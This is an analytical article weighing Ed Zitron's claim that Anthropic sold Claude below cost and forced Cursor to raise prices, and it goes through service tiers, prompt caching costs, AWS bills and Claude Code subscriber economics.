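# Ed Zitron on Anthropic's costs and AI coding tools such as Cursor

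## Zitron's subprime argument and the rival reading

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and publicist, is one of the best-known critics of the economics of generative AI. In 2025 he argued that Anthropic was selling access to its Claude models for less than it cost to run them. He claimed that Anthropic had begun to recover the money by charging coding startups more, especially the maker of the code editor Cursor, and that those startups were passing the increase on to programmers. He called this the beginning of a "subprime AI crisis".

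Zitron started the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At* in 2020 and the podcast *Better Offline* in 2024, according to the Nevada broadcaster KNPR (2025). He also runs a small public relations firm, EZPR. *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron*, a WIRED profile (Craggs, 2026), reports that he does publicity for AI companies. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) and judged both the predictions and the reasoning wrong. In November 2024, for example, Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% the next year. This record is a reason to check his numbers, though his argument about Anthropic concerns prices and costs, which outsiders can partly test.

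### Who pays whom

A programmer pays a subscription to Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor. When the programmer asks for code, Cursor sends the request to an AI model, often one of Anthropic's, which Anysphere pays Anthropic to use. Anthropic runs its models on computers rented from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, so some of the money they invest returns to them as payment for computing.

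The margins along this chain may be very thin. In *AI's Circular Psychosis*, Zitron cites a report by the newsletter Newcomer that Cursor was spending 100% of its revenue on Anthropic in August 2025. The figure came from a single investor, so it deserves some caution. Anthropic also competes with Cursor, its customer, by selling its own coding tool, Claude Code, directly to programmers.

Anthropic charges Cursor by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. *The Math Behind Your $20 Subscription of LLM models*, by beyond10x, puts a token at about four characters of English. The API price is the public retail price per token that developers pay to use a model through its programming interface. Anthropic's own cost per token could be higher or lower, and much of the dispute is about the difference between the two.

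Anthropic's own main costs are training and inference. Training means creating a model, and a company pays for most of it before the model earns anything. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost grows with every token.

Individual users, by contrast, often pay for a subscription with a monthly fee that stays the same however much they use, up to some limit. Such plans are risky for the seller because usage varies widely. One estimate, from beyond10x, is that a short question and answer takes about 500 tokens and a long research session with documents about 50,000. In September 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for its o1-preview model. If half the tokens are input and half are output, the short exchange costs just under two cents at those prices and the long session about $1.88. A $20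 subscription would cover more than a thousand short exchanges but only ten long sessions.

Coding is one of the more expensive uses of AI models. Zitron explained in *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis* that code is wordy and that a model has to read much of a project before it can safely change any of it. Mistakes use more tokens, since the model must then generate a correction. Coding agents use even more because they work in many steps, reading files, editing them, running tests and reading the results, and the model processes more text at each step.

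Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. When Anysphere announced $500 million in annualized revenue in mid-2025, it had taken in about $42 million in a month.

### The 2024 essay

Zitron, in *The Subprime AI Crisis*, set out the general argument in September 2024, before Cursor came into it. With the links he spelled out later, it runs as follows:

1. Model providers sell below cost. OpenAI was on course to lose about $5 billion in 2024 and Anthropic $2.7 billion, and Zitron took their prices to be a way of winning customers.
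2. Startups build products on those prices. Almost every startup with AI text features, he wrote, relied on OpenAI's GPT models or on Claude.
3. The providers eventually have to raise prices, because investors and cloud companies will not cover the losses forever.
4. The startups, whose costs have just jumped, charge their own customers more or give them less.
5. Customers leave. Zitron doubted that even large companies could justify the new prices for products he considered inessential.
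6. Revenue falls back up the chain. Startups buy fewer tokens, providers earn less, and the pressure to raise prices grows again.

Zitron guessed that prices close to actual cost would be ten to a hundred times higher, while admitting that he could not know without the companies' numbers. His own figures imply a much smaller increase. He put OpenAI's 2024 costs at about $4 billion for the servers that ran its models, $3 billion for training and $1.5 billion for staff, against revenue of between $2 billion and $4.5 billion. OpenAI could have covered all of this, including training, by charging roughly two to four times as much, provided no customers left. Microsoft was renting OpenAI those servers at a steep discount, but even at full price, which would about triple the $4 billion, the multiple would be under ten.

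The essay also allows the chain of events to start with customers. Companies finish their AI trials and stop paying, and the lost revenue forces providers to raise prices. This makes the theory hard to test from prices alone. A provider can also raise prices because demand exceeds its capacity or because it has a better model to sell. A price rise supports Zitron's argument only if the provider was losing money on the product.

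Technology companies have long sold at a loss to grow, and Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment raised this with Zitron in an interview, Bateman and Zitron (2025), *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*. Zitron replied that the sums for AI were much larger. By his count, AWS burned about $68 billion in today's money over nine years and Uber about $33 billion, whereas the infrastructure for OpenAI alone had cost over $100 billion. The comparison is loose, because a data centre can serve other customers, while the money Uber lost could not be reused.

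David Rosenthal, writing as dshr (2026), makes a stronger argument that prices must rise. He argues that once AI companies sell shares to the public, they will have to charge enough to earn a return on their enormous capital investments. That could be true even if every request already made a small profit.

### How far the mortgage comparison goes

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders gave risky borrowers mortgages with low introductory rates. When the rates rose, many borrowers could not pay, and their defaults spread to the banks and investors that held the loans. Zitron's comparison fits the introductory price well. Startups planned their businesses around a rate that someone else subsidized and could withdraw, and several layers of companies were exposed to the same change at once.

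The subprime comparison fits the rest of the story badly because there is no borrower in default. A programmer who dislikes Cursor's new price can cancel and owes nothing afterwards. Cursor can also send requests to a different company's model. Zitron anticipated this in 2024 and answered that cheaper providers, such as those running Meta's freely available Llama models, probably had the same losses. The blogger Martin Alderson argues more convincingly that switching is hard because developers want Anthropic's models in particular, even when they work inside Cursor. That preference gives Anthropic some power over prices, but these customers are still in a much better position than a homeowner with a mortgage.

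The nearest thing to mortgage debt is Anthropic's own obligations, at the other end of the chain. Zitron (2026), in *Exit Liquidity*, counts more than $430 billion that Anthropic cannot cancel. Anthropic would still have to pay it if demand fell.

### The 2025 pieces

Zitron returned to the argument four times in 2025:

- In early July Zitron announced that the crisis had begun, with Cursor as the main example. He now stated outright that providers' price rises would force the companies using their models to charge customers more.
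- Later in July, in *Anthropic Is Bleeding Out*, Zitron turned to Claude Code and claimed that Anthropic was very likely losing money on every subscriber.
- In September, in *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, he extended the claim to the whole industry and rejected the idea that inference was profitable anywhere.
- In October, in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, he published what he said were both companies' AWS bills, from sources with direct knowledge of them.

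The July and September pieces are largely behind a paywall. The October piece is free, quotes the July reporting on Anthropic's prices and restates the case against Anthropic, so it is the best place to judge the argument. It is more hedged than its headings suggest. Zitron wrote that he saw a pattern but could not say for certain why Cursor's costs had risen. He had also lowered his estimate of the necessary price increase, and now thought "a 100% price increase might work" for Anthropic if customers would put up with it.

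### The rival reading

Zitron's opponents mostly accept that Anthropic was losing money in these years but disagree with him about where it went. The Decoder reported Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that inference is "already fairly profitable" and that the largest cost is training the next generation of models. He said, "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year."

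Both halves of that sentence can be true. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model, and the next year the model brings in $2 billion after the cost of serving customers. The model has earned twice its training cost, but that same year the company spends $10 billion training a successor, so it reports a loss of $8 billion. The faster the company expands, the larger its reported losses, even though each model pays for itself.

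Amodei has an obvious interest in counting this way, and the method rests on assumptions that may fail. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, points out that customers must keep paying enough for each improvement, and that one disappointing model could leave a huge investment unrecovered. Free competing models could also shorten the time an expensive model can command a high price. And if a company has to train a new model every few months to keep its customers, training starts to look like an ordinary running cost. Zitron makes much the same complaint. He wrote in September that inference is "profitable" only if one leaves out training, staff, sales and other costs.

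People outside the AI companies have independently reached Amodei's conclusion about inference. In August 2025 Alderson estimated the raw computing cost of serving DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model that anyone can download, on rented Nvidia chips. As lennxa summarizes in *Are OpenAI and Anthropic Really Losing Money on Inference?*, Alderson estimated that $144 of chip time would process 46.8 billion input tokens, or about $0.003 per million. Even if Claude needed a hundred times as much computing, its input would cost 30 cents per million tokens. Output costs far more because a model can process a prompt in parallel but has to produce its answer one token at a time. Alderson called the exercise a complete oversimplification, and Claude's unknown size is a real weakness in it. Sean Goedecke, who also thinks that serving requests is profitable, concedes that nobody outside the labs really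 knows how big their models are.

The best evidence against this view concerns OpenAI. Zitron told Bateman that documents he had seen showed OpenAI spending $12.4 billion on inference from the start of 2024 to September 2025, and that inference alone was costing it two or three times its revenue. But that spending includes requests from the many people who use ChatGPT without paying, so it does not show that OpenAI was selling tokens to developers below cost. Zitron was more careful about Anthropic, saying he could not tell how much of its AWS bill was inference.

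Both sides may have been right, at different times. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's margin rose from minus 94% in 2024 to about 40% in 2025. If this is the gross margin, Anthropic spent $1.94 directly on serving customers for every dollar of revenue in 2024, the year of Zitron's essay, and about 60 cents in 2025. His claim that Anthropic sold below cost would then have been correct when he first made it but out of date when he applied it to Cursor.

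The rival reading also offers a different explanation for the price changes. A flat plan works as long as light users make up for heavy ones, and coding agents let heavy users consume far more. On this view, Cursor moved from a fixed number of requests to a monthly credit in June 2025 because the old plan no longer matched how people worked, and Anthropic need not have raised any price. The forum commenter dcre, in *How much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*, objects that the whole industry was moving to usage-based pricing that year, and that Zitron never explains what had become more expensive for Cursor.

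The two readings differ on three points. The first is whether a new charge from Anthropic or heavier use at the old prices caused Cursor's price change. The second is how much Claude Code subscribers cost Anthropic, since Zitron values their usage at API prices and his critics think the true cost is a fraction of that. The third is whether Anthropic's costs must rise along with its revenue, as Zitron concluded from the AWS bills. This last dispute has continued since Anthropic filed the prospectus for its planned public share sale in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as the record of a profitable company, and Zitron objects that calling it profitable takes a "stretched definition" of the word.

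## Did Anthropic's pricing force Cursor to charge more?

Cursor changed its prices within a month of several changes at Anthropic, and much of Zitron's case depends on the order of events in 2025:

- On 22 May Anthropic released two new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and opened Claude Code to everyone after a preview.
- On 30 May Anthropic added a page on "service tiers" to its documentation for developers, with a new option to reserve priority access.
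- On 16 June Cursor launched a $200-a-month plan and changed what its $20 plan included.
- On 18 June Replit, another AI coding startup, switched to "effort-based pricing", which Tessl (2025) describes as linking the charge to the complexity of the task.

### What Cursor changed

Cursor's $20 Pro plan used to include 500 "fast" requests a month, after which users waited in a slower queue. A request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. A subscriber who used only Sonnet therefore got 250 fast requests at 8 cents each, no matter how much work each one involved.

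From 16 June the plan instead included at least $20 of model use a month at API prices, according to Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*. Cursor also removed the limit on how many actions, such as reading a file or running a test, an agent could take in one request. Subscribers got unlimited use of "Auto", a setting in which Cursor picks the model, and could buy more use of a model of their choice at cost. The new $200 plan, Ultra, offered twenty times as much use as Pro for ten times the price.

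This was a small change for the average Sonnet user. A user on Cursor's forum quoted the company's estimate that $20 would cover about 225 Sonnet 4 requests, at just under 9 cents each, or about 650 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was more than before. It was much worse for heavy users. Another forum user reported that four responses used up $1.50, and Zitron cites a customer who spent $71 in a day.

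Cursor also explained the change badly. It had advertised the new Pro plan as unlimited with rate limits, and some subscribers learned of the $20 allowance only when they had nearly used it up. On 4 July Cursor (2025) apologized and offered full refunds for unexpected charges since 16 June.

Cursor said that the cost of requests had become more uneven. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, quotes the company: "New models can spend more tokens per request on longer-horizon tasks." Cursor said that most users' costs had stayed fairly constant, but that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. It did not mention a price increase by Anthropic, but this is only weak evidence against one, because Cursor may have had reasons not to blame its main supplier in public.

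Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, guessed that Cursor had been losing money on skilled users who packed a lot of work into each request. He also thought the era of tokens subsidized by venture capital might be ending. He and Zitron agree that users had been getting a subsidy, but in Willison's account the money came from Cursor's investors. Zitron's theory holds only if Anthropic provided a subsidy and then withdrew it.

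### The charge against Anthropic

Zitron equates the withdrawal with the service tiers, and his argument depends on prompt caching. A coding agent repeatedly sends a model much of the same text, including its instructions, the relevant code and the conversation so far. Prompt caching stores text the model has already processed so that later requests can reuse it. The customer pays extra to write the text to the cache, then a small fraction of the normal price each time the model reads it back.

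The service tiers gave developers three ways to use Claude. Standard access was the default, and batch access suited work that could wait. Priority customers committed to a certain number of input and output tokens per minute, on a specific model, for one, three, six or twelve months. In return, Anthropic handled their requests ahead of others and aimed for 99.5% uptime.

According to Zitron, this left Cursor to choose between an expensive commitment and slower service. He also argued that the priority tier raised the cost of caching, because each token written to the cache counted as 1.25 tokens if stored for five minutes and as two if stored for an hour. Because coding tools cache heavily, he believed Cursor "immediately took on" massive new costs and had to pass them on to its users. He called the tiers "rent-seeking". His main evidence that they caused Cursor to charge more was that the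 timelines matched.

The timelines fit several other explanations equally well. Claude 4, Claude Code and the service tiers all launched within eight days, so anything that happened in June came soon after all three. Claude 4 could have raised Cursor's costs by doing more work per request.

### The cache rates were mostly old

Anthropic had charged 25% extra for writing to the cache since August 2024, nine months before the service tiers. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024) lists that rate for all API customers, and lists the price of reading cached text as 10% of the normal input price.

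The one-hour rate was newer. Constellation Research's *Anthropic advances with Claude 4, APIs, MCP highlight a move upstack* reports that hour-long caching launched alongside Claude 4. But it was also an optional feature of the ordinary API. A copy of Anthropic's *Prompt caching* from early June 2025 lists it at twice the input price and does not mention a priority commitment.

Zitron considered the longer cache "effectively essential" for any background task of more than five minutes. That is true only if more than five minutes pass between calls to the model. The five-minute cache's timer restarts at no charge each time the model reads the cached text, so an agent that calls the model every few seconds can work for hours using the cheaper cache.

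Within the priority tier, 1.25 and 2 are multipliers for counting tokens against a customer's commitment. Anthropic's *Service tiers* also counts each token read from the cache as a tenth of a token, which Zitron leaves out. A customer that had reserved 100,000 input tokens per minute could therefore write 80,000 tokens per minute to the five-minute cache, or read a million from the cache. Anthropic handled requests beyond the reserved amount as standard requests.

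Luu's review of Zitron quotes the commenter Juho Snellman, who complains that the sources Zitron links to often mean something very different from what he says they do. The service tiers page is a fair example. It lists the numbers Zitron cites, but they are not a new surcharge.

### What one request costs

Suppose a programmer asks Cursor for a change and the agent calls Claude Sonnet 4 ten times. Each call includes the same 100,000 tokens of code and instructions plus 1,000 new tokens, and produces 1,000 tokens of output. For simplicity, assume later calls don't include the new text from earlier ones.

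In June 2025 Sonnet 4 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. With the five-minute cache, the costs are:

- 37.5 cents to write the 100,000 tokens once, at $3.75 per million
- 27 cents to read them nine times, at $0.30 per million
- 3 cents for the 10,000 new input tokens
- 15 cents for the 10,000 output tokens

The request costs 82.5 cents at ordinary prices. Under a priority commitment, it uses 225,000 input tokens of reserved capacity: 125,000 for the write, 90,000 for the reads and 10,000 for the new text. At $3 per million, those tokens cost 67.5 cents, and the output adds 15 cents. The total is the same because the counting rules have the same proportions as the ordinary prices.

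| How Cursor buys the request | Cost |
|---|---|
| Standard access, no caching | $3.18 |
| Standard access, five-minute cache | $0.83 |
| Standard access, one-hour cache | $1.05 |
| Priority access, five-minute cache, all reserved capacity used | $0.83 |
| Priority access, five-minute cache, half of reserved capacity used | $1.65 |

The priority figures assume that Anthropic sold commitments at its list price per token. Anthropic may have charged a premium, since its documentation gives no price for them and its *Meet with our AI experts* refers interested customers to the sales team. OpenAI says its own priority service costs more per token than standard processing.

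The last row best supports Zitron's case. A company pays for reserved capacity even when it doesn't use it, and programmers use much less at night than in the afternoon. The company could limit the waste by reserving only enough for its quiet hours and sending the rest as standard requests, but it would then lose priority at the busiest times, when priority matters most.

The example also shows how Cursor could lose money without any price increase by Anthropic. Under the old plan, this request used 8 cents' worth of a subscriber's allowance but cost Cursor 83 cents at list prices. Under the new plan, 24 such requests would use up the $20.

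### Did Cursor buy priority access?

Zitron states that Anthropic "forced" Cursor to adopt service tiers but cites no contract or source. The closest thing to evidence is Cursor's announcement of the Ultra plan. Cursor credited its partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which had let it "negotiate long term agreements for this volume of compute," and presented the agreements as the reason it could offer more use. The agreement with Anthropic could have included a priority commitment, but it could equally have been a bulk discount.

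Public prices don't show an increase either. Sonnet 4 cost the same per token as Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 3.5, and Opus 4 cost the same as Opus 3. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list no API price rise in mid-2025, though they omit the service tiers, so they are incomplete. In July, Anthropic raised the rate limits for both Claude 4 models. Pike notes in *Spending Too Much Money on a Coding Agent* that OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% on 10 June.

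Zitron could still be right if Anthropic privately raised Cursor's price. He says Cursor was Anthropic's largest customer, and it may have had a discount that Anthropic reduced or let expire. Neither the list prices nor the documentation would show that. But he didn't make that claim, and he offers no direct evidence for it.

He also inferred that the tiers probably caused Anthropic's revenue to jump, by his estimates, by $83 million between May and June. Revenue rose by about the same amount between June and July, so the June increase does not look like a one-off result of new charges. Anthropic has since stopped selling priority commitments and does not support them on its newest models, which would be odd if they were an effective way to extract money from coding startups.

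### Cursor's AWS bills

Zitron's October 2025 figures for Cursor's AWS bills are:

| Month in 2025 | AWS bill |
|---|---|
| January | $1.46 million |
| February | $2.47 million |
| March | $4.39 million |
| April | $4.74 million |
| May | $6.19 million |
| June | $12.67 million |
| July | $15.5 million |
| August | $9.67 million |
| September | $12.91 million |

The bill doubled in June, which fits the theory. But it had already quadrupled between January and May, before the tiers existed, while Cursor was growing very quickly. Zitron wrote that the costs "have never come down", but by his own figures they fell by 38% in August, while staying above the May level.

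A larger problem is that these bills are from Amazon. Zitron acknowledges that Cursor bought most of its model use directly from Anthropic and other providers, and a priority commitment to Anthropic would appear on Anthropic's invoices. Some of the AWS money probably did pay for Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's model service. But AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) dates Bedrock's own reserved tier for Claude to November 2025, and its *Amazon Bedrock now supports 1-hour duration for prompt caching* (2026) dates hour-long caching on Bedrock to January 2026. So the June bill can't include either charge.

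Zitron mentions provisioned throughput, an older way to reserve capacity on AWS, but says he sees no sign in the bills of a large minimum payment to Amazon. His remaining explanation is that the tiers made Anthropic's own API more expensive, so Cursor moved some users to models on Bedrock. That is possible, but he also gives other causes that don't require a price increase, including the heavy computing demands of Claude 4. He suggests that the August fall came from lost customers or a week of free access to OpenAI's GPT-5. The figures also cover storage, databases and ordinary servers, and don't separate these from AI models.

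### The 100% claim

A single investor told Tom Dotan of Newcomer that Cursor was spending all its revenue on Anthropic. Zitron repeats the claim from Dotan's report and does not independently confirm it.

If the investor was right, Cursor was paying Anthropic at least $42 million a month by the summer, leaving no revenue for OpenAI, Google, AWS or its own staff. That is believable for a startup that had just raised $900 million. It would show that Cursor was selling below cost, an important part of Zitron's story, but not why. Cursor's spending would take up the same share of its revenue if Anthropic had raised prices or if prices had stayed the same and flat-fee subscribers had run longer tasks. The forum commenter dcre's objection that Zitron never identifies what became more expensive applies here.

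### Competing with a supplier

Zitron also accuses Anthropic of raising Cursor's costs just as it launched a competing product. That accusation is unproven without evidence of a price increase. A stronger argument is that Anthropic could undercut Cursor without raising API prices. Cursor had to pay Anthropic for every token, while Anthropic could sell Claude Code for a flat monthly fee and pay only its own computing costs. If that fee bought more use than the same money would buy at API prices, Cursor could not match the offer without losing money.

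After the June change, one Cursor customer asked on the company's forum what advantage Cursor now had over using Claude Code or paying for the API directly. Willison pointed out that Anthropic's $200 plan had the same structure as Ultra, with twenty times the use for ten times the price, and that most programmers could not justify paying for both. So Anthropic was putting pressure on its largest customer, whatever its intentions.

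The two companies nevertheless kept working together. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes Cursor's engineers testing Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, and using it for their hardest problems.

### What happened afterwards

Zitron predicted that coding startups would pass their costs on to users. He also predicted that doing so would ruin the startups.

The first has held up well, since flat fees for unpredictable amounts of work have become harder to find. In August 2025, two months after making Auto unlimited, Cursor announced that it would charge $1.25 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for it. GitHub Copilot, which Zitron called Anthropic's second-largest customer, moved to token-based pricing in 2026.

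But Anthropic's list prices fell over the same period, while Zitron had expected providers to raise their prices repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 5 launched in June 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than Sonnet 4. It splits the same text into about 30% more tokens, which reduces the saving to roughly 13%. Anthropic had planned to raise the price to Sonnet 4's level that September but cancelled the increase. Opus 5 costs a third as much per token as Opus 4 did. Users' bills could still rise, because agents now do far more work per request.

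Cursor also became less dependent on Anthropic by developing its own coding model, Composer, which it could offer without paying another company's API price. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* discusses usage data from Cursor in which Composer was about five times as cost-efficient as leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor chose what to publish and had an interest in the result, but even a much smaller advantage would give it room to negotiate.

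Cursor avoided the predicted ruin and found a buyer, though Zitron had thought it had no realistic one. In April 2026, according to the data site Amplifying, SpaceX agreed to supply computing power for training Composer and took an option to buy the company for $60 billion, or else pay $10 billion to continue the collaboration. Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*, reported the purchase in June. The price was about six times the $9.9 billion at which investors had valued Anysphere, Cursor's maker, a year earlier.

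Cursor's high sale price does not prove that it was making money on its subscriptions, because SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, may have paid more for Cursor's users and engineers than for its profits. Zitron had warned in October 2025 that companies with their own models could take over the market of any startup that relied on someone else's. Cursor's sale to the owner of a rival model developer lends that warning some support, though Cursor's shareholders made a lot of money from the sale.

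## What Claude Code subscribers cost Anthropic

In *Anthropic Is Bleeding Out*, his July 2025 piece on Claude Code, Zitron concluded that Anthropic was losing hundreds or even thousands of dollars per customer. Programmers could use Claude Code on three monthly plans. Pro cost $20 and included only Sonnet 4. The two Max plans added the larger Opus 4, and cost $100 for five times as much use as Pro or $200 for twenty times as much.

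### How Zitron measured the losses

Claude Code keeps a log on the user's computer of the tokens it uses and the model that processed them. A free tool called ccusage reads these logs and multiplies each kind of token by its API price, counting cache writes and cache reads separately. The result, as nikiforovall explains in *Use ccusage*, is an estimate in dollars of what a subscriber would have paid on a pay-per-use plan. Subscribers can use this estimate to judge how good a bargain they are getting, and Zitron used it as a "relatively-accurate barometer" of what they cost Anthropic.

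Zitron found more than thirty reports from people whose use was worth, by his estimate, 200% to 3,000% of what they paid. He also mentioned use of as much as $10,000 on a $200 plan, which would be 5,000%. Some programmers set alarms at night so they could start again when their five-hour limit reset. Zitron also had his editor try the $20 plan, and building the skeleton of a browser game used about $2.50 in roughly an hour. Eight hours at that rate would use up the fee.

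Zitron acknowledged that the figures did not come from Anthropic, that the people who posted them were not a representative sample, and that Anthropic's real costs might be below its API prices. But he found it "hard to imagine that these examples are outliers". He also thought Anthropic might be losing money on every API call, because it was heading for a $3 billion loss that year. That doesn't follow, because the loss included the cost of training new models.

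### API prices are not costs

Suppose a subscriber on the $200 plan uses $1,000 worth of Claude at API prices. Whether Anthropic loses money depends on what it costs to serve those tokens. The percentages here are illustrative:

| Serving cost as a share of API price | Cost of serving this subscriber | Result for Anthropic | Use at which the plan breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | $800 loss | $200 |
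| 50% | $500 | $300 loss | $400 |
| 10% | $100 | $100 profit | $2,000 |

At 10%, a subscriber can run up usage worth ten times the fee before Anthropic loses money, so many of the cases in Zitron's range could have been profitable. Anthropic would lose $800 on the $10,000 subscriber at 10%, $4,800 at 50% and $9,800 at 100%.

Outsiders have tried to estimate what percentage of the API price Anthropic spends on serving subscribers. In a July 2025 forum thread about Zitron's piece, the commenter brilee thought it plausible that a subscriber paying $20 a month used about $100 of tokens at API prices. Anthropic would then break even only if serving those tokens cost it 20% of the API price.

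The argument resumed in 2026 with larger numbers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, Forbes had seen an internal Cursor analysis estimating that a subscriber on the $200 plan could use up to $2,000 of computing a month in 2025. A person who had seen analyses of Anthropic's spending put the 2026 figure at about $5,000.

In *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic $5k per Claude Code user*, Alderson replied that Forbes's sources had probably confused API prices with computing costs. He agreed that a heavy user could reach $5,000 at the API prices for Opus 4.6. AI Productivity's *The Real Cost of Claude Code* summarizes his estimate of the true cost, which is about a tenth of that, or $500. Claude's unknown size makes this estimate uncertain too, but even if Alderson is right, Anthropic loses $300 a month on such a user.

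AI Productivity also reports a different estimate by the developer Dani Akash, that heavy users cost $400 to $480 a month in computing. But this may be another API price. Akash put a typical session at 592,000 tokens, over 90% of them cache reads, and its cost at between 20 and 65 cents. At Sonnet 4's API prices, the cache reads alone would cost about 16 cents, so the figure is unlikely to be Anthropic's internal cost, which is much lower.

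Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility* identifies Anthropic's 40% margin for 2025 as a gross margin, which puts a rough ceiling on serving costs. If subscribers as a group paid less per token than API customers, serving costs averaged less than 60% of API prices. Serving costs are therefore unlikely to have been 100% of API prices for 2025 as a whole, but both 10% and 50% remain possible.

### Light users change the average

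People are more likely to post their usage when the number is startling. If five of 100 subscribers on the $200 plan each used $5,000 a month at API prices and the other 95 each used $200, the average would be $440, but anyone who saw only the five would put typical use at $5,000. Anthropic would collect $20,000 a month from the 100 subscribers and break even if serving costs were about 45% of API prices. It would make $15,600 if they were 10% and lose $2,000 if they were 50%.

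These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence about typical use. AI Productivity's summary of Alderson's argument puts the average Claude Code user at about $6 a day, with 90% of users under $12. If those are API prices and the average user works every day, the monthly total is $180. Anthropic would make money on that user under the $200 plan even if its serving costs equalled API prices. Under the $20 plan, it would make money only if serving costs were below about 11% of API prices, though people on the cheapest plan presumably use less than average. One commenter in the speckx thread used the $20 plan for a few hours on a few days each month, and claimed to be subsidizing the power users.

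People who don't program seem to use less. Non-coding users of Anthropic's Enterprise plan average under $75 a month, according to the company's prospectus, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

Still, a subscriber could run up a large total without extreme use. In the forum discussion *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, started by thebestmoshe, the user closewith described running a single copy of Claude Code with Opus for about five hours a day, four days a week. By late July 2025, that usage had come to about $1,800 for the month at API prices, on a $200 plan. If serving it cost Anthropic 10% of that amount, the company would have made $20 on this subscriber. At 50%, it would have lost $700. Zitron was therefore right that heavy use went beyond a few people gaming the system, but his sample could not show that Anthropic lost money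 on every subscriber, or even on the average one.

### The limits of summer 2025

Zitron had warned that the generous version of Claude Code might not last. From Monday 14 July, some subscribers on the $200 plan reached their limits much sooner than before, though Anthropic had not announced a change. SiliconANGLE's *Claude users experienced unannounced usage limit reductions* (2025) reports more than half a dozen service disruptions that week. Anthropic acknowledged slow response times but did not explain the limits. It also updated its help pages to say that it might restrict subscribers on its top plan who started more than 50 five-hour sessions in a month.

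On 28 July Anthropic announced that from 28 August it would keep the five-hour limit and add two weekly caps, one on total use and one on Opus 4. In an email to subscribers, which thebestmoshe posted, Anthropic said the change would affect fewer than 5% of them. It said it was adding the caps because account sharing, the resale of access, and people running Claude around the clock strained capacity.

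Most subscribers on the $100 plan could expect 140 to 280 hours of Sonnet 4 and 15 to 35 hours of Opus 4 a week. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* gives 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet and 24 to 40 of Opus for the $200 plan. A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber could reach the higher Sonnet figures only by running several copies at once. Anyone who hit a cap could buy more usage at API prices.

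Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's example of an extreme user, who "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Anthropic called such cases "very costly to support". This example makes Zitron's $10,000 case believable, though Anthropic did not say whether "tens of thousands" meant API prices or its own costs.

The 5% figure is the share of subscribers Anthropic expected to reach the new caps. The share who cost more than they paid could have been much larger or smaller. For example, at about 20 hours of Opus a week, closewith would have stayed under the new cap and could have kept using many times the fee's worth of Opus.

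### Losses, capacity or account sharing

Anthropic may have tightened the limits because heavy users were unprofitable, because it was short of computing capacity, or because people were sharing and reselling accounts. These explanations overlap, but some evidence helps distinguish them.

A weekly cap is a sensible response to account sharing, because several people taking turns on one account could use it day and night while staying within every five-hour limit. But Anthropic didn't say how many accounts people shared or resold, and one forum commenter, Wowfunhappy, doubted that people doing so could make up 5% of customers. Sharing also doesn't explain why the July tightening came in the same week as a run of outages.

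A capacity shortage explains that timing better. The Decoder's *Anthropic appears to tighten the usage limits for Claude code* notes that the limits already varied with the load on Anthropic's servers. In 2026, surging demand again brought tighter limits and outages, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* predicted that a lack of computing power would hold back Anthropic's growth.

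On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for individual subscribers at the same time and stopped reducing them at peak hours. Amodei said the deal was meant to raise subscribers' limits. If Anthropic had imposed the limits mainly to stop losing money on each subscriber, extra computing capacity would have been a poor reason to relax them.

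Anthropic may also have been willing to lose money to keep customers. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes OpenAI trying to attract Claude's heaviest users that same month. Anthropic was more cautious with the weekly caps, which limit how much a subscriber can cost in total, than with the five-hour limits, which mostly spread demand through the day. It raised the weekly caps only temporarily, by 50% from 13 May to 19 July, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). Anthropic relaxed the five-hour limits first, which suggests that peak demand was the more urgent problem but that the total cost of heavy users still mattered.

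A shortage of computers can also make a subscriber expensive, even if serving them is cheap. As brilee pointed out, a computer busy with a subscriber's request can't serve an API customer who would pay full price. Suppose a request costs Anthropic $1 to serve and would sell for $10 through the API. Serving it to a subscriber costs Anthropic only $1 when computers are idle, but when every computer is busy and API customers are waiting, Anthropic also loses the $9 profit it would have made on an API sale.

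### What changed in 2026

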